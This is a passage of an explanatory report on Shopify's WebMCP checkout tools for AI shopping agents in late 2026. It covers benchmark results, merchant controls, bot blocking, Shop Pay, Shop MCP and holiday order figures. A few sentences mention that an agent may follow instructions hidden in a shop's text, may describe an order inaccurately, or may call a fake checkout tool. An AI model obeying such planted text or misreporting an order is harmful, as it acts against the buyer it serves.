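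The evidence on reliability is weaker. Sixty successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because a method that fails 5% of the time would complete 60 checkouts in a row about once in 22 tries. Browser automation failed in four of 60 checkouts, a rate of 6.7%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 16%, which overlaps with the range of 0% to 5% for the other method.

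If the two methods were equally reliable, the probability that all four failures in the 120 attempts would occur with the same method is about 0.12, or one in eight, by Fisher's exact test. Researchers conventionally look for a probability below 0.05. A fifth browser failure would have lowered the probability to 0.057, and a sixth to 0.027.

These calculations also treat the attempts as independent. If Shopify repeated a few orders many times, one awkward address field could have caused all four failures, and the 60 attempts would provide less information than 60 independent ones. The tools may well be more reliable, but the test supports the claim about speed much better than the claim about reliability.

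### Why the tools should be faster

With the tools, the agent needs fewer model turns because one tool call can fill in several fields and return the updated order. If each turn takes two seconds, 10.3 seconds allows about five turns and 27.4 seconds about 14. Five turns would be enough to read the checkout, add an address, choose delivery, select a payment method and place the order.

Errors are also easier to fix with the tool. If the postcode is wrong, the tool can return a message that identifies the problem. On the page, the agent has to notice the warning, which may be small red text outside the visible part of the form. In *Why WebMCP matters*, Weiss (2026) complains that the early demonstrations he saw showed the user the agent "fumbling around the site".

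Experiments with other systems suggest that most of the time saving comes from querying the model less often. *GraphPilot* (2026) tested an agent for phone apps that uses a knowledge graph to plan a whole task at once. The agent made 1.03 model queries per task, compared with 4.54 for two older agents, and cut the waiting time by 67% to 70%.

Giving the model less text to process cuts cost more than it cuts response time. *webMCP* (2025) tested pages with structured descriptions of their contents, using an academic system that appears to be separate from the browser standard. On shopping tasks, the model processed 79% fewer tokens, but its response time fell by only 13%. On simple logins, it processed 54% fewer tokens but took 20% longer.

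### What outside tests found

The closest outside test is nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), completed in August, before Shopify's checkout tools existed. It covered 49 tasks on eight websites, including an appointment book, a ticket seller and an online shop. Some agents used WebMCP tools, while others worked from screenshots, the page's code or both. Each method got three attempts per task, and some counts combine two sets of attempts. The test included 2,352 runs in total.

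Steiner and colleagues built four simulated shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest graphics card or completing a checkout. One group of agents read the shops' pages and clicked, while another called the shops' MCP tools. Those tools ran on a server instead of in the page, so this comparison is less direct.

| Test | Speed with tools | Cost with tools | Success: tools | Success: operating the page |
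|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify, checkouts | 2.7 times as fast | 58% lower | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| nekuda, all tasks | 3 to 4 times as fast | 67% to 91% lower | 97% | 84% to 94% |
| nekuda, four long transactions | 8.5 times as fast | 91% lower | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Steiner and colleagues, all tasks | 4.7 times as fast | 48% lower | 62% | 57% |

For nekuda's long transactions, each of the 20 results covers one method on one task and counts as a success if most attempts passed.

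All these tests found that tools were faster and cheaper, and Shopify's speed ratio is the smallest in the table. Shopify's browser automation also seems to have been quick. In nekuda's test, the methods that operated the page took 83 to 159 seconds to put a T-shirt in the cart and check out as a guest. The times aren't strictly comparable, because Shopify's agents may have started on the checkout page or had a saved address, but there is no sign that Shopify compared tools with unusually slow browser automation.

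The T-shirt order is also the best evidence against assuming that tools are more reliable. All 21 attempts with WebMCP tools failed, after 12 to 23 seconds, while 14 of the 27 attempts without them succeeded. Only four other attempts with tools failed in the whole benchmark. The agents used several models, so the problem was most likely in that shop's tools, which perhaps didn't cover a payment step.

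When the tools covered the whole job, they worked well even on complicated forms. Every attempt to register two people for a workshop succeeded, with or without tools, but agents with tools took 10 to 18 seconds and those without took 47 to 121 seconds.

The result at nekuda's shop shows why a test shop is a limited guide to real stores. A real store may have checkout apps with steps that Shopify's tools don't cover, and an agent that clicks through the checkout might complete some of those steps without waiting for the buyer. The result doesn't mean that Shopify's tools have the same fault, because Shopify wrote both the checkout and the tools, and its own agents completed 60 orders.

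Steiner and colleagues found that agents using MCP tools did clearly better on cart and checkout tasks than agents that operated the pages, scoring 0.92 out of 1 compared with 0.77. The score, called F1, gives partial credit when an agent gets only some of the items right. However, they tested models from 2025, and newer models are better at using pages.

### What 17 seconds means for a buyer

Shopify measured only the checkout, so its figures leave out finding the product and comparing it with others. They probably also leave out the time a buyer needs to read the order, log in to Shop Pay or approve the payment in a banking app. The tools don't speed up any of the buyer's own steps.

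Suppose the kettle buyer spends a minute checking the order and 30 seconds on the bank's request. Using Shopify's figures, the purchase would take about 100 seconds with the tools and 117 without them, a saving of 15%. The saving hardly matters if the buyer takes five minutes to notice a message from the agent.

The storefront tools could save more time than the checkout tools. In nekuda's test, adding a T-shirt to the cart took 7 to 11 seconds with tools and 27 to 59 seconds without them. A buyer who asks for a complete purchase would benefit from both.

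The lower cost matters mainly to the company running the agent. Shopify reports the saving only as a percentage, but in nekuda's test a typical task cost about a cent or less with tools and between 2 and 11 cents without them. Few buyers would choose a shop to save ten cents on running an agent, but the savings would add up for a company that handles a million purchases a month.

### Small models and better browser agents

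Shopify also argues that tools let people use cheaper models. It accepts that the models behind browser automation will improve, but considers a powerful model excessive for a simple task. If a page offers clear tools, a simple model might be enough, perhaps one that runs on the buyer's device. Running it there could cut the cost further and keep more of the buyer's data off other companies' servers.

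nekuda's results offer some support for this. The five methods with WebMCP tools each succeeded in 97% to 98% of attempts, even though they used different models. Filling in a known address is fairly easy once the tool specifies what it needs.

Choosing a product is harder than checking out. When Steiner and colleagues gave agents vague requests, such as finding a compact keyboard for remote work, GPT-4.1 with MCP tools returned exactly the right set of products only 11% of the time. GPT-5 did substantially better with the same tools. A small model might therefore be good enough for checkout but not for choosing the product.

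Better models also weaken the reliability case for tools. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared agents that used a graphical interface with agents that sent text commands, keeping the model, task and available operations the same. The two groups scored within four points of each other, and the agents using the graphical interface did better in two of four competitions. The paper also cites earlier work in which the gap narrowed with successive generations of Anthropic's Claude models.

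Speed may be a more lasting advantage. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on 343 tasks in 14 computer applications. Two agents that worked through the screen completed 73% and 75% of the tasks, more than an agent that typed commands. But the typing agent took 141 seconds on average, compared with 288 and 622 for the other two. The agents ran on different set-ups, so the interface may not explain the whole difference.

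Browser automation could also close part of the speed gap by planning several actions at once, as GraphPilot does, instead of calling the model before every click. This is harder at a checkout because the form can change after each entry.

A small model that can fill in a checkout in ten seconds may still describe the order inaccurately or follow instructions hidden in a shop's text, and a speed test doesn't measure either problem.

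## What merchants and shoppers have gained, and what it costs them, October to December 2026

When a browser agent buys the $60 kettle, the store makes the sale on its own website. The buyer sees the store's branding, the checkout's usual rules apply, and the store gets the customer's contact details as with any other order. Shopify tells developers that the store also remains the merchant of record.

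The merchant doesn't see the conversation that led to the sale. If the buyer turned down a more expensive kettle from the same store because of its return policy, the agent's company may have a record of that, but the store sees only an order for the cheaper one.

Merchants did not have to build anything. When nekuda examined Shopify stores in July, it found the same storefront tools at Reebok, Steve Madden and Fenty Beauty as at the ice-cream maker Salt & Straw. A shop with no developer on staff had the same tools as the large brands, whereas ChatGPT's Instant Checkout had required each merchant to connect its systems first.

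The tools can help merchants complete sales that buyers would otherwise have abandoned, but they don't bring in new customers. *Your Shopify Storefront Is Now Agent-Callable* (Kessler, 2026) points out that a browser or agent has to open a site before it can find out that the site has tools. Kessler, who works for an agency that manages online stores, wrote in August, before the checkout release. The limitation still applies, because the checkout tools appear only once a buyer has reached the checkout.

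Nobody has published how many sales would have been lost without the tools. Shopify has long advertised that Shop Pay raises conversion, the share of shoppers who complete a purchase, by up to 50% compared with guest checkout. That figure comes from a consulting firm's 2023 study of human shoppers. It is a poor guide to agents' purchases because part of Shop Pay's appeal is that people don't have to type, which matters much less when an agent does the typing.

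### A checkout that came switched on

Merchants didn't have to opt in to the checkout tools. In a changelog entry that McSaveney quotes, Shopify said the tools "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration". Greenberg, the Shopify product manager who shared the test results, said the tools would reach all eligible merchants gradually, according to 24matins' *Les agents IA passent à la caisse sur Shopify* (2026).

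In October, McSaveney found no documented way to turn the tools off, and that doesn't seem to have changed. Shopify's documentation still describes an off setting only for Hydrogen storefronts. No entry title in Shopify's developer changelog for October and the first weeks of November mentions such a setting.

Merchants have more control over other AI channels. The Letter Two's *Shopify and Google Develop New Open Protocol* (2026) reports that they can manage direct selling on Google and Microsoft from a settings page in Shopify's admin. Dynamic Business' *Five things changing for Shopify merchants this quarter* reports that since the autumn they have also had a "Knowledge base" page, where they approve the facts that agents may share about their store, such as return windows and shipping destinations. However, merchants cannot decide whether an agent can place an order.

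There is a reasonable case for leaving the tools on by default. They let an agent do what the buyer could do on the same page, and removing them wouldn't keep agents out. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT might use ordinary browser functions if a page has no suitable tool. Turning the tools off would probably make agents slower and might not reduce their number by much.

Some merchants have good reasons to delay agent checkout. A wine shop might need to test its age checks first, and a store with many payment disputes might want to wait until it can tell which orders came from agents. One indirect way to do this is to install a checkout app with a step that the buyer must complete. This should bring a person back to the page for every order, but it would also add a step for customers who shop without an agent, which is a serious drawback for most stores.

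### Pop-ups, checkout apps and extra sales

Many stores interrupt shoppers to offer a discount in exchange for an email address, invite them to spin a prize wheel or ask them to confirm their age. McSaveney warns that an agent either ignores these interruptions or gets stuck on them.

Whether an agent has to close a pop-up or can ignore it probably depends on how the agent is working. An agent that calls `update_cart` can ignore a newsletter box because the tool changes the cart directly, but one that has gone back to clicking has to close the box first. Ignoring pop-ups can also cause problems. If a wine shop asks for the customer's age only in a pop-up on its home page, an agent might fill the cart without anyone answering, so it is safer to ask in a required step at the checkout.

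The sale can stall at every such step. A buyer who has stepped away won't see a request to accept the terms for an engraved kettle, and may not come back to it. Merchants that have collected checkout apps over the years now have a reason to remove the ones they don't need.

Merchants are also likely to lose some add-on sales. When someone adds a kettle to the cart, a store may open a panel that suggests descaler and a matching teapot. The panel also opens for an agent, but the agent has instructions to buy one kettle, and the buyer may be reading the chat instead of looking at the panel. Shopify hasn't released figures on how the average order changes, so the size of this loss is unknown.

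Weiss expects agents to help with larger purchases. People planning a home improvement project often benefit from asking someone experienced in a shop what else the job requires. An agent could give this advice online, using the store's tools to find the materials. Agents might then add items when the buyer has a project in mind, but not when the buyer has asked for one thing.

Agents also depend on the quality of a store's data. Kessler advises merchants to replace names such as "Style A" and "Style B" with actual colours or materials. A person can look at the photographs, but an agent asked for the olive version has nothing to match. Stock counts matter too, because an agent will report a sold-out item as available if the store's records are out of date. Policy pages should give the return period in the first sentence. Kessler's agency sells this kind of work, but he acknowledges that merchants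 should do it anyway and that few shoppers were using the tools when he wrote.

### Knowing that an agent placed the order

A merchant may not be able to tell which of its orders came from browser agents. In August, Kessler noted that Shopify had not announced a separate sales channel for WebMCP or any guidance on attribution (working out which advertisement, link or partner led to a sale). He expected an agent's cart changes to look like a shopper's in the store's analytics, and advised merchants to treat agent activity as unmeasured until they had tested this.

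The checkout tools didn't supply the missing attribution, because update_checkout ignores any that an agent sends. There may therefore be less record of the agent's role when it completes a sale in the buyer's own tab than when it only supplies a link with a tracking label.

Suppose the kettle shop pays for a search advertisement, the agent opens it while comparing prices, and the buyer orders an hour later. The shop might credit the advertisement with the sale, although the buyer never saw it. If agents visit many stores for each purchase, the shop could also see more visits and a lower conversion rate without losing any customers.

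The same gap affects returns and fraud. A merchant that can't separate agent orders can't tell whether buyers return those goods more often. Shopify's autumn update included a tool for writing and testing fraud rules, according to Dynamic Business. A merchant would have to be careful with it, because a rule that flags orders completed within ten seconds, for example, could stop the customers the checkout tools are meant to serve.

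### Bot defences and the Walmart case

Walmart's accidental blocking of agents came to light in October 2026, weeks after Meta had featured the retailer as a Muse partner at its Connect conference. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) describes the likely cause. The button that asks visitors to confirm they are human interrupts the agent, and if the agent fails the check, the site ejects it. A Muse user couldn't tell whether the block was accidental or deliberate.

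People also complained on social media about blocks at eBay, Zillow, Pizza Hut, Adidas and several airlines. Some suspected Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and had changed its default settings for bots on 15 September. Cloudflare said it had no precise data to share, so the suspicion remains unproven.

Some of the refusals were deliberate. United's terms forbid automated tools without written permission, and Delta said it had no arrangement that let outside agents book flights. Yelp accepts automated traffic only through a paid data licence. eBay said it didn't ban all shopping agents, but some users reported that it had suspended their accounts, which is much worse for a shopper than a failed order.

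Shopify merchants face a smaller version of Walmart's problem. An agent in the buyer's own browser uses the buyer's cookies and usual internet connection, so it should look less suspicious than an agent in a data centre. But it may move through a store in a way no person would. Weiss worries that sites will mistake these shoppers for bots and block them or give them worse service. He hopes Web Bot Auth signatures will help.

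A signature helps only if the bot filter checks for it. A merchant that added its own protection before agents became common may have a filter that checks only behaviour. McSaveney advises store owners to examine their defences.

Meta is working with Walmart, Stripe and five other companies on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, partly to distinguish software acting for a customer from malicious bots. The standard may overlap with Web Bot Auth and the Universal Commerce Protocol, in which case merchants would have another system to support.

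### Dependence on Shop Pay

Merchants can still accept other wallets and new cards, but the buyer has to step in for those, so Shopify's own Shop Pay is the most convenient option for someone using an agent. Shop Pay comes with Shopify Payments, as McSaveney notes, so a store that uses a different processor may miss the main benefit of the checkout tools. If agents become a common way to shop, such a store will have a stronger reason to switch to Shopify Payments, which would benefit Shopify because it earns money from processing payments.

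Shopify also added local payment methods such as MB WAY, Satispay and PayNow to Shop Pay in the autumn, Dynamic Business reports. This helps shoppers who don't pay by card, and gives merchants in countries where those methods are used another reason to rely on Shopify.

A saved wallet makes it just as easy to buy from a competitor. Someone with an account and a saved card at a kettle shop might go back there to avoid typing everything again. With Shop Pay, an agent can use the same address and card at any other store that accepts the wallet, so the first shop still has the customer's details but loses that small advantage.

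### What shoppers gain and who can use it

Shoppers gain most in safety, because an agent can pay from a logged-in Shop Pay wallet without the card number or store password that earlier methods often required. The tools should also reduce typing errors, since an agent that uses a saved address doesn't have to type it in. But if the buyer has moved, the agent may send the order to the old address. Shopify's test measured how many checkouts agents completed, which doesn't show how often they would choose the wrong saved address for a real customer.

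An agent may save shoppers more effort by finding the right product than by filling in the checkout. Weiss gives the example of trail running shoes with a drop (the difference in height between heel and toe) of no more than 5 millimetres. Many stores don't let shoppers filter by drop, so a person has to open one product page after another. An agent can read the details of each shoe for them.

These benefits require a Shop Pay account, a supported browser and an agent that can call the tools. Few shoppers in New Zealand had such an agent in October. McSaveney considered this good news for local retailers because it gave them a few months to prepare.

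### Shop MCP

On 13 October, two weeks after the checkout release, Shopify opened Shop MCP, which gives agents a way around several of these limits. Buyers don't need a particular browser. Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* describes 17 tools that let an agent search more than a billion products, build carts, take payments and track orders. Developers don't need an individual agreement with Shopify, and their agents can do basic searches without a key. Shopify requires the buyer to approve the total and payment method before an order goes through, which gives stronger protection than the browser tools do.

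Accounts differ on where the purchase happens. EconoTimes, citing Shopify's changelog, reports that the checkout opens at the merchant's store, while Radar Digital writes that the buyer can pay without leaving the assistant. Both may be right if the store's system runs the checkout and the buyer sees only an approval request. The difference matters to merchants because a buyer who never opens the store's page won't see its branding. Either way, the order appears in the merchant's admin with its other sales.

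Shop MCP also works at stores that don't use Shopify. The buyer authorises the purchase in the Shop app, and the agent receives the details of a single-use card. In this case the agent does handle a card number, but one that can't be reused. Because the agent enters the card details at the retailer's own checkout, it can run into the same bot defences that stopped agents at Walmart.

Shopify doesn't yet notify an agent when the buyer has approved an order or the payment has gone through. The agent has to keep calling get_checkout to find out, according to Radar Digital. If it checks too rarely, the buyer will be left waiting for confirmation, but constant checking will create a lot of unnecessary requests.

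Shopify had a commercial reason to build the service. Its earlier product search sent shoppers to the merchant's site to pay, and they often gave up there, EconoTimes reports. Shopify has also suggested that developers could eventually earn money from promoted placements, products that merchants pay to have shown. In October it extended a test of these placements to include Shop Campaigns, according to its changelog. A shopper who asks for the best kettle may then see one whose seller paid for the placement, and will need to know whether the agent labels it as an advertisement. This is less of a problem with the WebMCP tools because they work on a store the buyer has already opened.

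The new service looks like the better option for developers who couldn't get permission to complete orders through Checkout MCP, so it may draw some of them away from browser agents, especially developers who want to serve people on phones.

### Which agents call the tools

Most of the partners Shopify has announced don't appear to use the checkout page's tools. According to Dynamic Business, buyers could pay with Shop Pay inside Muse, Claude Duet and Instinct by early November, so the Muse integration, still pending at the start of October, had apparently launched. Shopify says the agents never receive card details, and that Mastercard, Visa and Discover supply payment tokens instead. The tokens and Kaziukėnas's reading of Muse's code both suggest the server route rather than the page's tools.

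On the browser side, Weiss names ChatGPT's desktop app and Cloudflare's Kitesurf as products that support WebMCP, which lets an agent call a page's tools but doesn't require it to. The agency Blend Commerce put 12 tools on a draft website to match Shopify brands with its research and services. Google's inspection program found all 12 and ran one, and OpenAI's Codex ran another. In one test, ChatGPT found the tools but did its own research without them.

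That was an informal test of an agency's website, and it involved no purchases. An agent may be more likely to call complete_checkout than a tool that recommends articles, because otherwise it would have to work through a payment form. But the result shows that a merchant can't assume an agent will use the tools just because it can see them.

Counting websites gives a misleading picture of WebMCP adoption, because Shopify adopted the standard on behalf of many shops. The MACH Alliance found close to 200 verified sites in a directory of WebMCP users. Many of the shops had the same ten tools, such as search_catalog and proceed_to_checkout, which match the set Shopify installed.

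Merchants also have no good way to test what agents will do. Weiss explains that developers can try their tools with a plain AI model, but not with a full commercial agent, which adds its own instructions, software and security checks. The kettle shop could confirm that a model can use update_checkout and still not know how ChatGPT would handle a customer's order.

In an engineering post on 1 December, Shopify discussed the difficulties of running the tools at scale and proposed changes to how agents use websites. Weiss, who wrote the post, had listed several unsolved problems in October, including how a site can monitor what an agent's user experiences, how it can get a clear signal from the person, and how browsers can protect people from malicious tools.

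The group developing WebMCP has also decided to let sites control which embedded frames can register tools, which should reduce the risk of a fake complete_checkout tool. It has agreed that the standard will cover agents built into browsers, in browser extensions and running on the page itself.

Apple's WebKit team has the more basic objection that websites shouldn't be able to detect AI agents, which it sees as assistive technology like the screen readers blind people use. A call to a WebMCP tool reveals that an agent is present, so a store could treat that customer worse. Weiss replies that stores can already do this with bot detection, and that honest identification would protect more agent users than it harmed. The Walmart case supports him on accidental blocks but doesn't address the worry about deliberate ones. Safari users won't get the tools unless WebKit agrees.

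### Orders over the holiday season

In the first big test of demand, Shopify's merchants sold $18.1 billion of goods from 27 to 30 November, 24% more than a year earlier, and received 6.6 times as many orders through AI, according to Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026). New customers made up about twice as large a share of those orders as in other channels. In *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales*, Nichols (2026) attributes part of the sales increase to AI.

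Orders that come through AI can include ones that people placed themselves. A person who asks ChatGPT for a kettle, follows the link and pays without help would normally count as an AI referral. The high share of new customers is consistent with people placing these orders themselves, because AI search can introduce them to shops they don't know, while the checkout tools work only once they have reached the shop.

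News reports didn't always distinguish orders placed by agents from orders referred by AI. In the headline *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, Ehsan (2026) credits agents with the growth. Rijo had used the same multiple for AI-referred orders weeks earlier, in a report on Shopify's third-quarter results, so the two may well be the same figure. Ehsan adds that nobody had put a dollar amount on the channel, so 6.6 times last year's orders could still be a small number.

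Counts of orders placed by agents themselves are much lower. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts them at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) puts Shopify's Black Friday sales at $7.6 billion. If agents placed the same share of Shopify orders, and their orders were of average size, they would have bought about $1.2 million of goods from Shopify merchants that day. This is a rough estimate, since agents may be more or less common at Shopify stores than elsewhere.

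Muse placed 53% of AI agents' orders, according to figures from the fraud-prevention company Forter reported by The Agile Brand Guide. If Muse also accounted for 53% of the $1.2 million, all other agents together would account for less than $600,000, and those using the checkout tools would account for only part of that.

But such counts could miss some browser agents. When an agent works in the buyer's usual browser, with the buyer's login and home address, an outside company may mistake the order for one the buyer placed personally. The true number of agent orders could be several times higher, though still tiny compared with ordinary sales.

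Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* that traffic from AI shopping agents on commercetools, a rival platform for online stores, quadrupled from the month before during the week of Black Friday. Most of it came from personal agents. Retailers have to serve these visits whether or not they lead to a sale, and a shopper buying one kettle can have an agent compare prices at 20 stores.

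None of these figures separates orders placed by browser agents from other AI sales. Shopify could probably count those orders most easily, because agents that use complete_checkout call it on Shopify's own checkout page.
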